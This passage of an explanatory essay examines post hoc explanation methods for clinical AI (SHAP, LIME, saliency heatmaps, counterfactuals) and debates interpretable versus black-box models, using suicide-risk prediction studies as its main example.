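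In practice, software has to approximate the shares. The hospital model that Brown and colleagues built in Chicago has 55 inputs, which can form about 36 quadrillion sets, so a program samples some of them or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. The program also has to calculate scores using only some of a patient's inputs, and most models can't accept missing values. SHAP fills the gaps by averaging over possible values. A common simplification treats the inputs as independent of one another, so the program may combine one patient's age with another's career and have the model score a 20-year-old with 25 years of military service. The scores for such impossible patients affect a real patient's shares.

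LIME creates many altered versions of a patient's record, scores them with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, so the formula's weights can lack one or more of the properties that SHAP guarantees.

### What the shares don't tell a clinician

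A factor's share of the score isn't a reliable guide even to how the model's own output would change without that factor. A clinician who sees 3 points next to "recent discharge" might conclude that the patient's risk would be 6% without it. But the model gives 4% to a patient who has only a previous attempt, so the score would fall by 5 points, from 9% to 4%.

Even an explanation that is true to the model may not explain the patient's real risk, because a factor can predict an outcome without causing it, as with the missed appointments. If the hospital kept the patient in longer, he would have no recent discharge and a lower score, but he might be no safer when he eventually went home.

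The shares also don't show how the factors work together. Separately, the two factors add 3 points and 1 point, so the other 4 of the 8 points come from the combination. SHAP splits those 4 points equally between the factors. A model with no such interaction, which gave 6% for a previous attempt alone, 4% for a recent discharge alone and 9% for both, would produce the same shares of 5 and 3.

The shares also don't show whether the score is right. If only 2% of patients like this one later attempted suicide, the model's 9% would be far too high, but SHAP would still divide it into a baseline of 1% and shares of 5 and 3 percentage points.

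Even for a model that anyone can read, the shares depend on the patients in the comparison group. For linear models with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee calculate an input's share by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The points score from the start gives two points for a previous attempt and one for a recent discharge. Suppose that 10% of patients in both a general practice and a crisis clinic have a recent discharge. If 5% of the general practice's patients have a previous attempt, a patient with both factors gets a share of 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 for the attempt and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the discharge. If 60% of the crisis clinic's patients have a previous attempt, the same patient gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the attempt there and still gets 0.9 for the discharge, so recent discharge ranks first even though the score gives it half as many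 points.

### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap comes from the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software calculates this for every pixel and colours the ones with the largest effect.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid of patterns. It uses gradients to estimate how much each pattern raises the score for a particular diagnosis, then marks where the most important patterns occur. It is popular partly because developers can apply it without altering or retraining the network, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) notes, but the resulting map is coarse.

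Both methods give a location, but as Nicolson and colleagues pointed out, a location doesn't show what the model detected there. Suppose a model for collapsed lungs produces a heatmap that is bright over the right side of the chest. The patient's right lung has collapsed, but a surgeon has put a tube into that side to treat it. The heatmap might look much the same whether the lung or the tube raised the score. A model that relied on the tube would do well on patients who had already been treated but miss those who still needed treatment.

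### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Showing a clinician similar cases from the training data avoids some of this difficulty, because she can judge for herself what they have in common. The chest X-ray model in *Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19* has an atlas of patches from its training images. The atlas includes a patch under a label only if the model gave that label a probability of at least 0.9. The software arranges the patches on a two-dimensional map by how similar the network's internal measurements of them are.

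Patches that are close together on such a map may look alike to a radiologist for a different reason than the one that led the network to group them. She may see two cloudy areas of lung where the network has matched the contrast of two scanners. The cut-off of 0.9 selects patches about which the model was confident, but its confident predictions can be wrong. Prototype models calculate their output by comparing the image with stored examples, so the examples are part of how the model reached its answer. If a separate program finds the similar cases afterwards, they may have played no part in the answer.

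Software finds a counterfactual by altering the patient's inputs until the prediction changes. Suppose a hospital using the two-factor suicide model flags anyone at 5% or above. The patient with both factors is at 9%. He would be at 4% without the recent discharge and at 2% without the previous attempt, so either change would remove the flag. If the hospital lowered the cut-off to 3%, only the absence of the previous attempt would remove the flag, and the counterfactual would consist only of a change that nobody can make.

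Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, unlike a SHAP share or a heatmap, by entering the altered record and reading the new score. A counterfactual that passes this check is true of the model. But a model with hundreds of inputs will usually have many counterfactuals for one patient, and the developer's settings determine which ones the clinician sees.

### Scrambling the model to test the heatmap

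Checking a heatmap is harder, because nobody knows what the correct one would look like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether the heatmap changes when the model does. They took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned remained. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. If a heatmap describes what the network learned, it should change greatly when the learned weights are replaced.

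The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps, and those from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed much the same even when the whole network was random.

The team also tested integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. When they randomised the network, the signs of the values changed, so what had counted for the prediction might now count against it, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. But the outline of a bird in one test photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

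Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct ones. They observe that if a heatmap stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned from shuffled labels. The team also found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

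Researchers soon found similar failures in medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two sets of images. Five failed the weight-randomisation test on one set and two on the other. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria, which also covered how well the maps located abnormalities and how reproducible they were.

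The different counts for the two sets of images point to a weakness in the test, which *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) examined. If a picture contains only one object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed. A method that fails on one task can therefore pass on another, so a hospital that wants to know about its own model would have to run the test on that model with its own images.

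The test is still routinely used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model designed to show developers how much each patch of an image contributed. The maps changed greatly after randomisation, and the researchers took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a map calculated from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights did, so a heatmap can pass without being faithful to the model.

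### Heatmaps against radiologists

A more clinical test is whether a heatmap picks out the part of the scan that a radiologist would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common findings, and all seven consistently did worse, according to *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley's report in the radiology press.

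Researchers usually score such comparisons in two ways. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the area a radiologist outlined. Intersection over union is the area that the heatmap and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the heatmap covers 100 squares of a grid, the outline covers 60 and they share 40, the score is 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33.

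Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Small abnormalities are also easy for a tired doctor to miss, so the maps were weakest where a doctor would especially welcome help. Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident.

This is good evidence against using heatmaps to find disease, but weaker evidence about whether heatmaps are faithful to the model. When the bright patch falls outside the radiologist's outline, the heatmap may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model was responding to the wrong thing. A safety inspector would most want to see the second kind of heatmap, even though it scores badly. A heatmap might also score well by tracing anatomical outlines without depending much on the model.

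The radiologists' outlines have since become a standard test set. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 study, used them to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network that scores each patch of an image separately and combines the scores to produce its output. A map of those scores shows what went into the output, so no second method is needed to reconstruct it. The reader still has to work out what the network responded to inside a patch.

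### When two methods give different reasons

A developer who applies SHAP and LIME to the same prediction may get two different lists. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about this. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said the explanations often disagreed. They mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs and cared which ones appeared, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One described a refused loan for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards refusal and another counted it against refusal.

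Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of inputs that appear in both methods' lists of top inputs, divided by the length of one list. If two methods each name five risk factors for a patient and share three, their feature agreement is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same direction. The team then compared six methods across four datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed.

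They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The data scientists used such tools for a living. A clinician has less to go on, because she will normally see only one list and won't know that the developer could have installed a different method and shown her a different list.

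The two methods can disagree and both be right about the model. For the points score in the crisis clinic, the gradient is the number of points per factor, so it ranks the previous attempt first by 2 to 1. SHAP ranks the recent discharge first by 0.9 to 0.8. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each factor, while SHAP measures how this patient differs from the clinic's average patient. A clinician who sees only a heading such as "main reasons for this score" can't tell which ranking she is reading.

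Developers can also reduce disagreement when they train a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way of training that makes different methods explain the model more similarly and lets the developer control how much they agree. This would make explanations somewhat less confusing for clinicians, but two methods can agree on an unfaithful account. The paper takes no position on how much such explanations are worth and treats them as one of several signals for checking a model.

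### Are such explanations a false hope?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue from failures of this kind that current methods are unlikely to bring any of the benefits advocates expected when the decision is about an individual patient. Those benefits were trust among health workers, transparent model decisions and less bias. The clinician has to guess what an explanation means, and the explanation can be wrong even if the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers tested models rigorously, on patients from the original hospital and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

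*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case about regulation. Many of the AI devices the FDA had cleared were black boxes, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post hoc ones. Babic and colleagues fear that these would falsely convince doctors that they understood the model better.

Both arguments allow explanations for some purposes. Ghassemi thinks developers and hospitals should use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. An auditor can look at thousands of heatmaps, notice that many are bright over the same corner of the image, and run further tests before deciding anything. A doctor with one heatmap and one patient often has to decide without further tests.

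Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the criticisms but reply that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. This reply has some force for suicide risk models, because validation can show how often a model's flags are right, but not whether one patient's flag depends on a mistake in the record. A clinician could search the record for mistakes without an explanation, but with hundreds of inputs she wouldn't know which mistakes affected the flag. The reply still depends on the explanation being faithful to the model, which is in dispute.

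Ghassemi also joined Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, more than 40 people in all, in writing a broader attack, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Part of their argument is almost definitional. A post hoc method uses a simpler second model to describe a black box. If the simpler model were completely faithful, people could read it in place of the original, which would then no longer be a black box. They conclude that the explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, without claiming to explain how it works inside.

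The argument shows that no short explanation can fully describe a complex model, but a partial description can still be true. "Without the recent discharge, this patient's score would have been 4%" can be correct however complicated the model is. Problems arise when a clinician mistakes a narrow statement like this for a full account. Afroogh and colleagues themselves accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. By 2026 the disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a partial and possibly unfaithful explanation is worth showing to the clinician making the decision, which depends partly on what she thinks it means.

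### What clinicians make of the explanations

Developers rarely find out whether their explanations are true to the model. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiac care. Almost half of the studies didn't evaluate the explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict when heart failure is about to get worse. Everyone saw the same patient's result with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a two-condition rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mainly because the bars were quick to read and resembled familiar charts. Ten ranked the rule last because it mostly told cardiologists what they already knew.

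Their comments suggest that people can like an explanation without understanding it. The interviewers had briefly introduced each format, but six participants mistook the three rows of counterfactuals for measurements of one patient over time. Others were unsure what a SHAP value was.

Several participants also drew the conclusions that these methods don't support. One cardiologist thought the counterfactuals showed which treatments to pursue to lower the patient's risk. Another said he would take the SHAP chart into account when setting doses. Nine of the 15 commented favourably on what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the prediction's accuracy, although SHAP divides up a wrong prediction in the same way as a correct one.

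Other participants spotted the problem. One counterfactual lowered the risk score by raising the patient's haemoglobin, and a cardiologist warned that a colleague might respond with an inappropriate blood transfusion. An internist objected that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that weighed heavily in the model. These clinicians avoided the mistake because they knew which blood values cause problems and which merely accompany them. The study measured satisfaction but didn't test comprehension, so it can't show how common each misreading would be in practice.

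Clinicians also have to know what the inputs mean. Between 2022 and 2024, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany looked at a SHAP display for a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. Seven had called an explanation essential. The display listed measurements from body scans, such as the state of particular muscles and of the fat around the torso. Seven of the 13 said they knew these features, but when questioned further, some knew little more than the names. Ten said they couldn't use the explanation to judge whether the tool was right. Only two thought they could, both specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but wouldn't normally treat these patients or explain the result to them.

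In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed alerts with conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a model that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the top three factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out. For the other, both methods included the relevant vital sign but ranked it differently.

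The clinicians weren't much troubled by the conflict. They said they would examine the patient whatever the list contained, and several trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. This is sensible when an alert's main use is to send someone to the bedside, but it also suggests that the list of factors would change little about what happened next.

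But the researchers chose only correct alerts for the exercise, so the interviews can't show what clinicians would do with conflicting explanations of a false alarm, when a misleading list could do more harm. The clinicians also tended to judge an explanation by its plausibility, meaning how well it matched their own view of the patient. One doctor preferred one method's list because it fitted what the doctor already believed. A model that gives eight hours' warning may well rely on something other than the vital sign that eventually sets off the alarm, so the list that looked wrong to the clinicians could have been the more faithful of the two.

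## Must an explainable model be less accurate?

Developers could avoid doubts about whether post hoc explanations are faithful by building a model that people can read directly. Many don't, because they expect such a model to predict less accurately. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (Holm, 2024) describes this trade-off for a hypothetical model that predicts depression in general practice. The developer may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that a doctor can understand, although Holm says only that readable models are "perhaps less accurate".

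It is reasonable to expect a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, because a flexible model can reproduce every pattern that a simple formula can, as well as many others. In the two-factor suicide model used to explain SHAP, for example, half of the 8-point rise came from the combination of the two factors. A score that only adds up points for each factor would miss that half. The developer could add extra points for the combination and the score would still be easy to read, but with 400 inputs, a score with a line for each of the 79,800 possible pairs would be too long for anyone to read.

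A model flexible enough to fit any pattern can also fit coincidences in its training data, such as an unusual diagnosis that three patients who attempted suicide happened to share. Whether the complex model predicts better for new patients depends on how complicated the real patterns are and how many cases it learns from.

### What the asthma rule showed

The best-known argument for accepting a less accurate model comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, well above logistic regression's 0.77. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2019) notes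 that the researchers still discarded the neural networks for simpler models that people could understand.

They did so because one of the project's models, a set of if-then rules, contained the pattern that Blackman and Veerapen discuss, in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of dying. Hospitals had often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment had lowered their risk. Using the rule to decide whom to admit could have denied patients with asthma the same treatment.

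Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem. The patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care, so the asthma rule would have made the predictions more accurate. The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern once they knew about it, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about.

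Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible kind of readable model on pneumonia data. It has a separate curve for each input, showing how the risk changes with that input, and it adds up the values from these curves and from a limited number of pairwise combinations. A doctor can look at the part for asthma, and a developer can change or remove it. The model had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, a black box that averages many decision trees. So, at least for this task, a readable model didn't have to be much less accurate.

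A suicide model could make the same kind of mistake. If a clinic phones patients every day after a suicide attempt, and the calls help, a model trained on its records may rate those patients as safer than they would be without the calls. A manager who used the model's scores to decide whom to call could then stop calling patients who needed the calls. Someone who knew about the calls could spot the mistake in a short formula, but probably not in a black box.

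### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers are often wrong to assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, is mainly about structured data with inputs that are meaningful in themselves, such as age or the number of previous admissions. She says complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data once the developer has prepared the inputs carefully.

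Part of her argument is that when an outcome is hard to predict, many different models fit the data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary black box that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A few if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

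Rudin admits that a readable model can be harder to build than a black box, because finding a short formula that performs well may take more computing and expert help. A company also can't easily charge for a formula that anyone could copy. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well.

### London's case for proven accuracy

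Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it stabilises mood. Doctors reasonably relied on trials showing that these drugs helped. Medicine's theories of how treatments work have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence than a well-conducted test. A hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can explain it may therefore harm patients.

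This argument is strong when the black box is clearly more accurate, but it doesn't apply when the two models perform equally well. Rudin's rule allows a black box when no readable model performs as well. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often black boxes are more accurate, which researchers can measure.

But the pneumonia case raises a problem for London, and measuring the gap doesn't solve it. A lithium trial tests what happens when doctors give patients the drug, whereas most tests of prediction models only compare predictions with old records. Such a test would have favoured the asthma rule. To meet London's standard, a hospital would have to test what happens to patients when clinicians use the model. A readable formula would then be less necessary as a safeguard, but few suicide models have had that kind of test.

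### Simple and complex models on the same health records

The largest direct comparison for suicide risk supports Rudin's argument. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used records of 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. It compared an existing logistic regression that used about 100 predictors with new models that used about 1,500, including the detailed timing of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits over the previous five years.

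The new models were a larger regression, a random forest, a neural network and ensembles that averaged their predictions. The team tested all of them on patients whose records it had kept out of the training of the new models. The AUCs for the 90 days after a visit were:

| Model | Suicide attempt, after a specialist visit | Suicide attempt, after a general medical visit | Death by suicide, after a specialist visit |
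|---|---|---|---|
| Original regression, about 100 predictors | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.823 |
| Larger regression | 0.850 | 0.839 | 0.815 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.794 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.821 |
| Ensemble of the last three | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The ensemble did best in every column, but never beat the original regression by more than 0.014. The random forest did clearly worse than the regression at predicting deaths after a specialist visit. Only about one such visit in 4,300 was followed by a death, so the forest may have had too few deaths to learn from. Shortreed and colleagues credit much of the original model's performance to experts' choice of its predictors, which is the kind of preparation Rudin recommends.

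Two models with similar AUCs can still differ at the cut-off that a hospital uses. Shortreed and colleagues also looked at the riskiest 1% of specialist visits. The original regression caught 16.0% of the visits that came before an attempt, and the ensemble caught 18.2%. That is roughly 660 more visits in the test data, which isn't trivial, but the ensemble also flagged about 3,000 more visits overall. An attempt followed 11.1% of the visits it flagged (its positive predictive value), compared with 10.4% for the regression.

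The ensemble also overestimated risk by less than the original regression for the riskiest visits. It predicted an average risk of 12.3% when the actual rate was 11.1%, while the regression predicted 14.9% when the actual rate was 10.4%. Developers can often correct such overestimates by rescaling the scores, which doesn't make the formula harder to read. The ensemble's AUC was also higher than the regression's, by 0.018 for men and 0.007 for women, so the gain can be larger for some patients even when the average is small.

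The real gaps may be slightly larger, because the original regression may have been trained on some of the test visits. Shortreed and colleagues doubt this mattered much, since that model had performed almost identically on training and test data when it was first developed. They also describe a Swedish study with a very similar result. Its best ensemble used 425 predictors and had an AUC of 0.875, while a logistic regression with 100 predictors reached 0.872.

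### Is a regression with 100 predictors readable?

A clinician could follow the arithmetic of a 100-predictor regression on paper, but she couldn't keep it in her head during an appointment. Shortreed and colleagues say that even logistic regression becomes complex as the number of predictors grows. Their result shows that hospitals can do without random forests and neural networks, but not that a ten-line score would perform as well.

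Such short scores exist, including the Durham Risk Score for suicide attempts, described by Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues (2021) in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*. But Shortreed and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison, and their results can't be compared with those of a short score tested on other patients, because the AUC depends on who the patients are. A model will have a higher AUC in a mixed group of healthy people and patients in crisis than among patients in crisis alone, who are more alike.

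A 100-predictor regression still has practical advantages over a black box. An auditor can check the sign of every coefficient and would probably notice if the formula treated a dangerous condition as protective. Programmers have fewer inputs to extract from the records, and the calculation is fast enough not to slow the record system. According to Shortreed and colleagues, the US Veterans Health Administration chose a simpler model with fewer predictors when it put suicide risk prediction into clinical use.

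### How accurate are suicide models of any kind?

Small differences between simple and complex models matter less if none of them predicts suicide well. The predictive values given at the start come from a 2025 meta-analysis of 53 studies by Spittal and colleagues. Across the studies that followed groups of patients over time, the average AUC was 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm treated in hospital. Specificity was about 95%, but sensitivity was about 45%, so the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

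Reported accuracy varied far more with study design than it did between the model types Shortreed and colleagues compared. For self-harm, case-control studies had an average AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. An AUC of 0.93 reported for a neural network may therefore mainly reflect how the researchers selected patients.

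Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning models are no better than the older risk scales, and too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. Their judgement that the models are no better seems too harsh. Velupillai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the older scales had an average sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79%, so people who had the outcome were about 2.7 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk. For suicide, Spittal and colleagues' pooled figure for machine learning is 9.9 times. The comparison is rough because the cut-offs, patients and follow-up times differ, but a flag from a newer model does seem to be stronger evidence of risk than a high score on an older scale. Both approaches miss roughly half of the people they are meant to find.

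*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), another systematic review, is more optimistic. It identifies five models that performed well in external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. It criticises researchers for producing too many models that nobody validates, and recommends publishing models in a form that others can test. Researchers can easily do this for a regression formula by printing its coefficients, but an outside team can't test a black box unless the developers share the software.

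### Adding a model to a clinician's assessment

Complexity is also easy to confuse with the benefit of using any statistical model at all. Nonacs (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*, summarises a study led by Kate Bentley, who also led the Boston focus groups. It covered 89,957 patients whom 2,577 clinicians had assessed at 12 hospitals. (The figure of 812,114 that Spittal and colleagues list for this study is evidently the number of assessments, about nine per patient.) After each assessment, the clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then trained models on the 87 items that clinicians had recorded during the assessments, and compared the two for suicide attempts within 90 days:

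| Setting | Patients who made an attempt | AUC of the clinician's rating | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The gains of 0.10 to 0.16 are around ten times as large as the gain Shortreed and colleagues got from added complexity. The models used only information the clinicians had already written down, but combined it better, particularly in emergency departments, where the clinicians' ratings were only a little better than chance. Part of the gain may come from the rating format, since four levels can't rank patients as finely as a probability can.

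Spittal and colleagues report that the best model was a random forest. But Nonacs gives no result for a simpler formula using the same 87 items, so the study can't show whether the random forest was necessary. An Australian study described by Velupillai and colleagues suggests that it may not have been. In that study, clinicians with a checklist predicted which patients would be at high risk over the next three months with an AUC of 0.58, while a form of regression that drops the less useful predictors reached 0.79. Holm cites a similar finding from psychology, a 1970 review in which statistical predictions equalled or beat those of clinicians.

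### When 95% of flags are false

The earlier example, in which only about 2% of flags were right, also came from Bentley's study. A model closer to the averages that Spittal and colleagues found does a little better. Suppose a health system applies a model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity to 100,000 patients, 500 of whom will attempt suicide in the following year.

| | Will make an attempt | Won't make an attempt | Total |
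|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 4,975 | 5,225 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 94,525 | 94,775 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 250 ÷ 5,225, or about 5%. The model also leaves half of those who will make one unflagged.

Raising the sensitivity does little to reduce the proportion of flags that are false, which depends mostly on specificity. Velupillai and colleagues consider a method with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population with the same rate. It would find 450 of the 500 patients but also flag 9,950 others, so a little over 4% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at a sensitivity of 50%, the model could wrongly flag only 250 of the 99,500 patients who won't make an attempt, which requires a specificity of about 99.75%. Shortreed and colleagues' comparison provides no evidence that more complex models would reach that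 specificity.

The software can produce an explanation for each of the 4,975 false flags as easily as for the 250 true ones. Two patients might have identical records, including a previous suicide attempt and a recent discharge from a psychiatric hospital. The model would give them the same score and the same explanation, even if only one of them went on to make another attempt. The explanation would be plausible in both cases, and it may also be faithful in both. A directly interpretable model, such as a points score, doesn't solve this because it would also give both patients the same total for the same reasons.

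In one sense the model is right about both patients. About 5% of flagged patients make an attempt, compared with about 0.3% of the others, so a flag identifies people at much higher risk. The explanation can be accurate about why a patient is in the high-risk group. But a clinician who reads a list of serious risk factors may take it as evidence that this patient will make an attempt, and forget that about 19 in 20 flagged patients won't.

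Shortreed and colleagues say that such low predictive values rule out relying on a model for coercive measures such as involuntary admission, but that it could still prompt further assessment. Velupillai and colleagues argue that even a slight reduction in risk could save many lives if the intervention is cheap enough to offer widely. Spittal and colleagues oppose both uses. They want clinicians to assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare, without sorting them by predicted risk.

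### Why a Dutch hospital chose the complex model

Developers don't always compare a complex model with a readable one before choosing. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed a team at GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands. Two data scientists, advised by clinicians and other experts, used the records of 5,044 patients to predict suicide incidents within a month among people in hospital with severe mental illness. They chose extreme gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, because they wanted the most accurate predictions possible.

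When the data scientists presented the results, the clinicians saw the model's potential but said that good performance wasn't enough. They wanted to know why a patient's risk was high, so that they could trust the model, plan treatment and account for their decisions. Some feared that a decision based on a black box would be harder to defend than one based on an established protocol. The data scientists then made explainability a core requirement and planned a dashboard that would show the reasons for each alarm. Hummel and colleagues learned about the clinicians' views mainly through the development team, so the clinicians might have put their objections differently.

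The team responded by keeping the complex model and explaining it afterwards. Hummel and colleagues describe this as part of a wider conflict between accuracy and understanding, and say that the complex model improved accuracy. But they don't report how a simpler model performed on the same patients, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the clinicians would have lost by using one.

The project's accuracy target wasn't demanding either. The institution wanted 70% to 90%, and overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. In the example of 100,000 patients, a model that never flagged anyone would be right 99.5% of the time, and the model in the table only 94.8%. Patients in a psychiatric hospital are at higher risk, but the same problem arises wherever most patients don't have the outcome.

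A simpler formula wouldn't have made everything clear, because some of the inputs were hard to interpret. The records contained no measure of how well patients got on with their clinicians, so the team used the number of main practitioners a patient had had during the stay. A dashboard that gave "poor therapeutic relationship" as a reason would really be reporting staff changes. The team also used software to score the mood of staff's daily notes on each patient, and even a short formula that included this score would be partly a black box.

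### Where the trade-off is real

The mood score points to the kind of data that simple models handle less well. In coded health records, people have already done much of the interpretation. A doctor has listened to the patient and entered "depression", and a formula can give that entry a weight. In a conversation, meaning depends on how the words fit together. "I want to die" and "I don't want to die" share most of their words, and a formula that only counts words can easily confuse them.

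*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction in Youth Crisis Text Line Users* (Thomas, 2025) compared two models for classifying suicidality in 1,348 chat sessions with people aged 14 to 25 at krisenchat, a German crisis helpline. Three trained raters had sorted the sessions into those with no suicidal content, those with suicidal thoughts, and those with more advanced signs such as intent or preparation. One model used a pretrained language model, which represents words according to their context. The other represented each word by a fixed set of numbers, regardless of context.

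The language model had an average AUC of 0.89, and the simpler text model 0.77. The gap was widest for the most serious category, where the language model identified 72% of helpline sessions and the simpler model only 28%. This gap is much bigger than any that Shortreed and colleagues found in health records.

But both models are neural networks, so neither is directly interpretable, and Thomas needed SHAP to show which words had influenced the language model. The comparison shows that modelling context helps, but not how well an interpretable model would do. Thomas also acknowledges that the gap may be overstated, because the simpler model was prepared less carefully, and mentions earlier work in which decision trees using word lists from a validated dictionary beat a neural network. The sample was small, and at least one printed confidence interval must be an error, because it runs from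 0.97 to 0.86. The models also learned to match raters' judgements of a chat's content, which is easier than predicting what a person will do months later.

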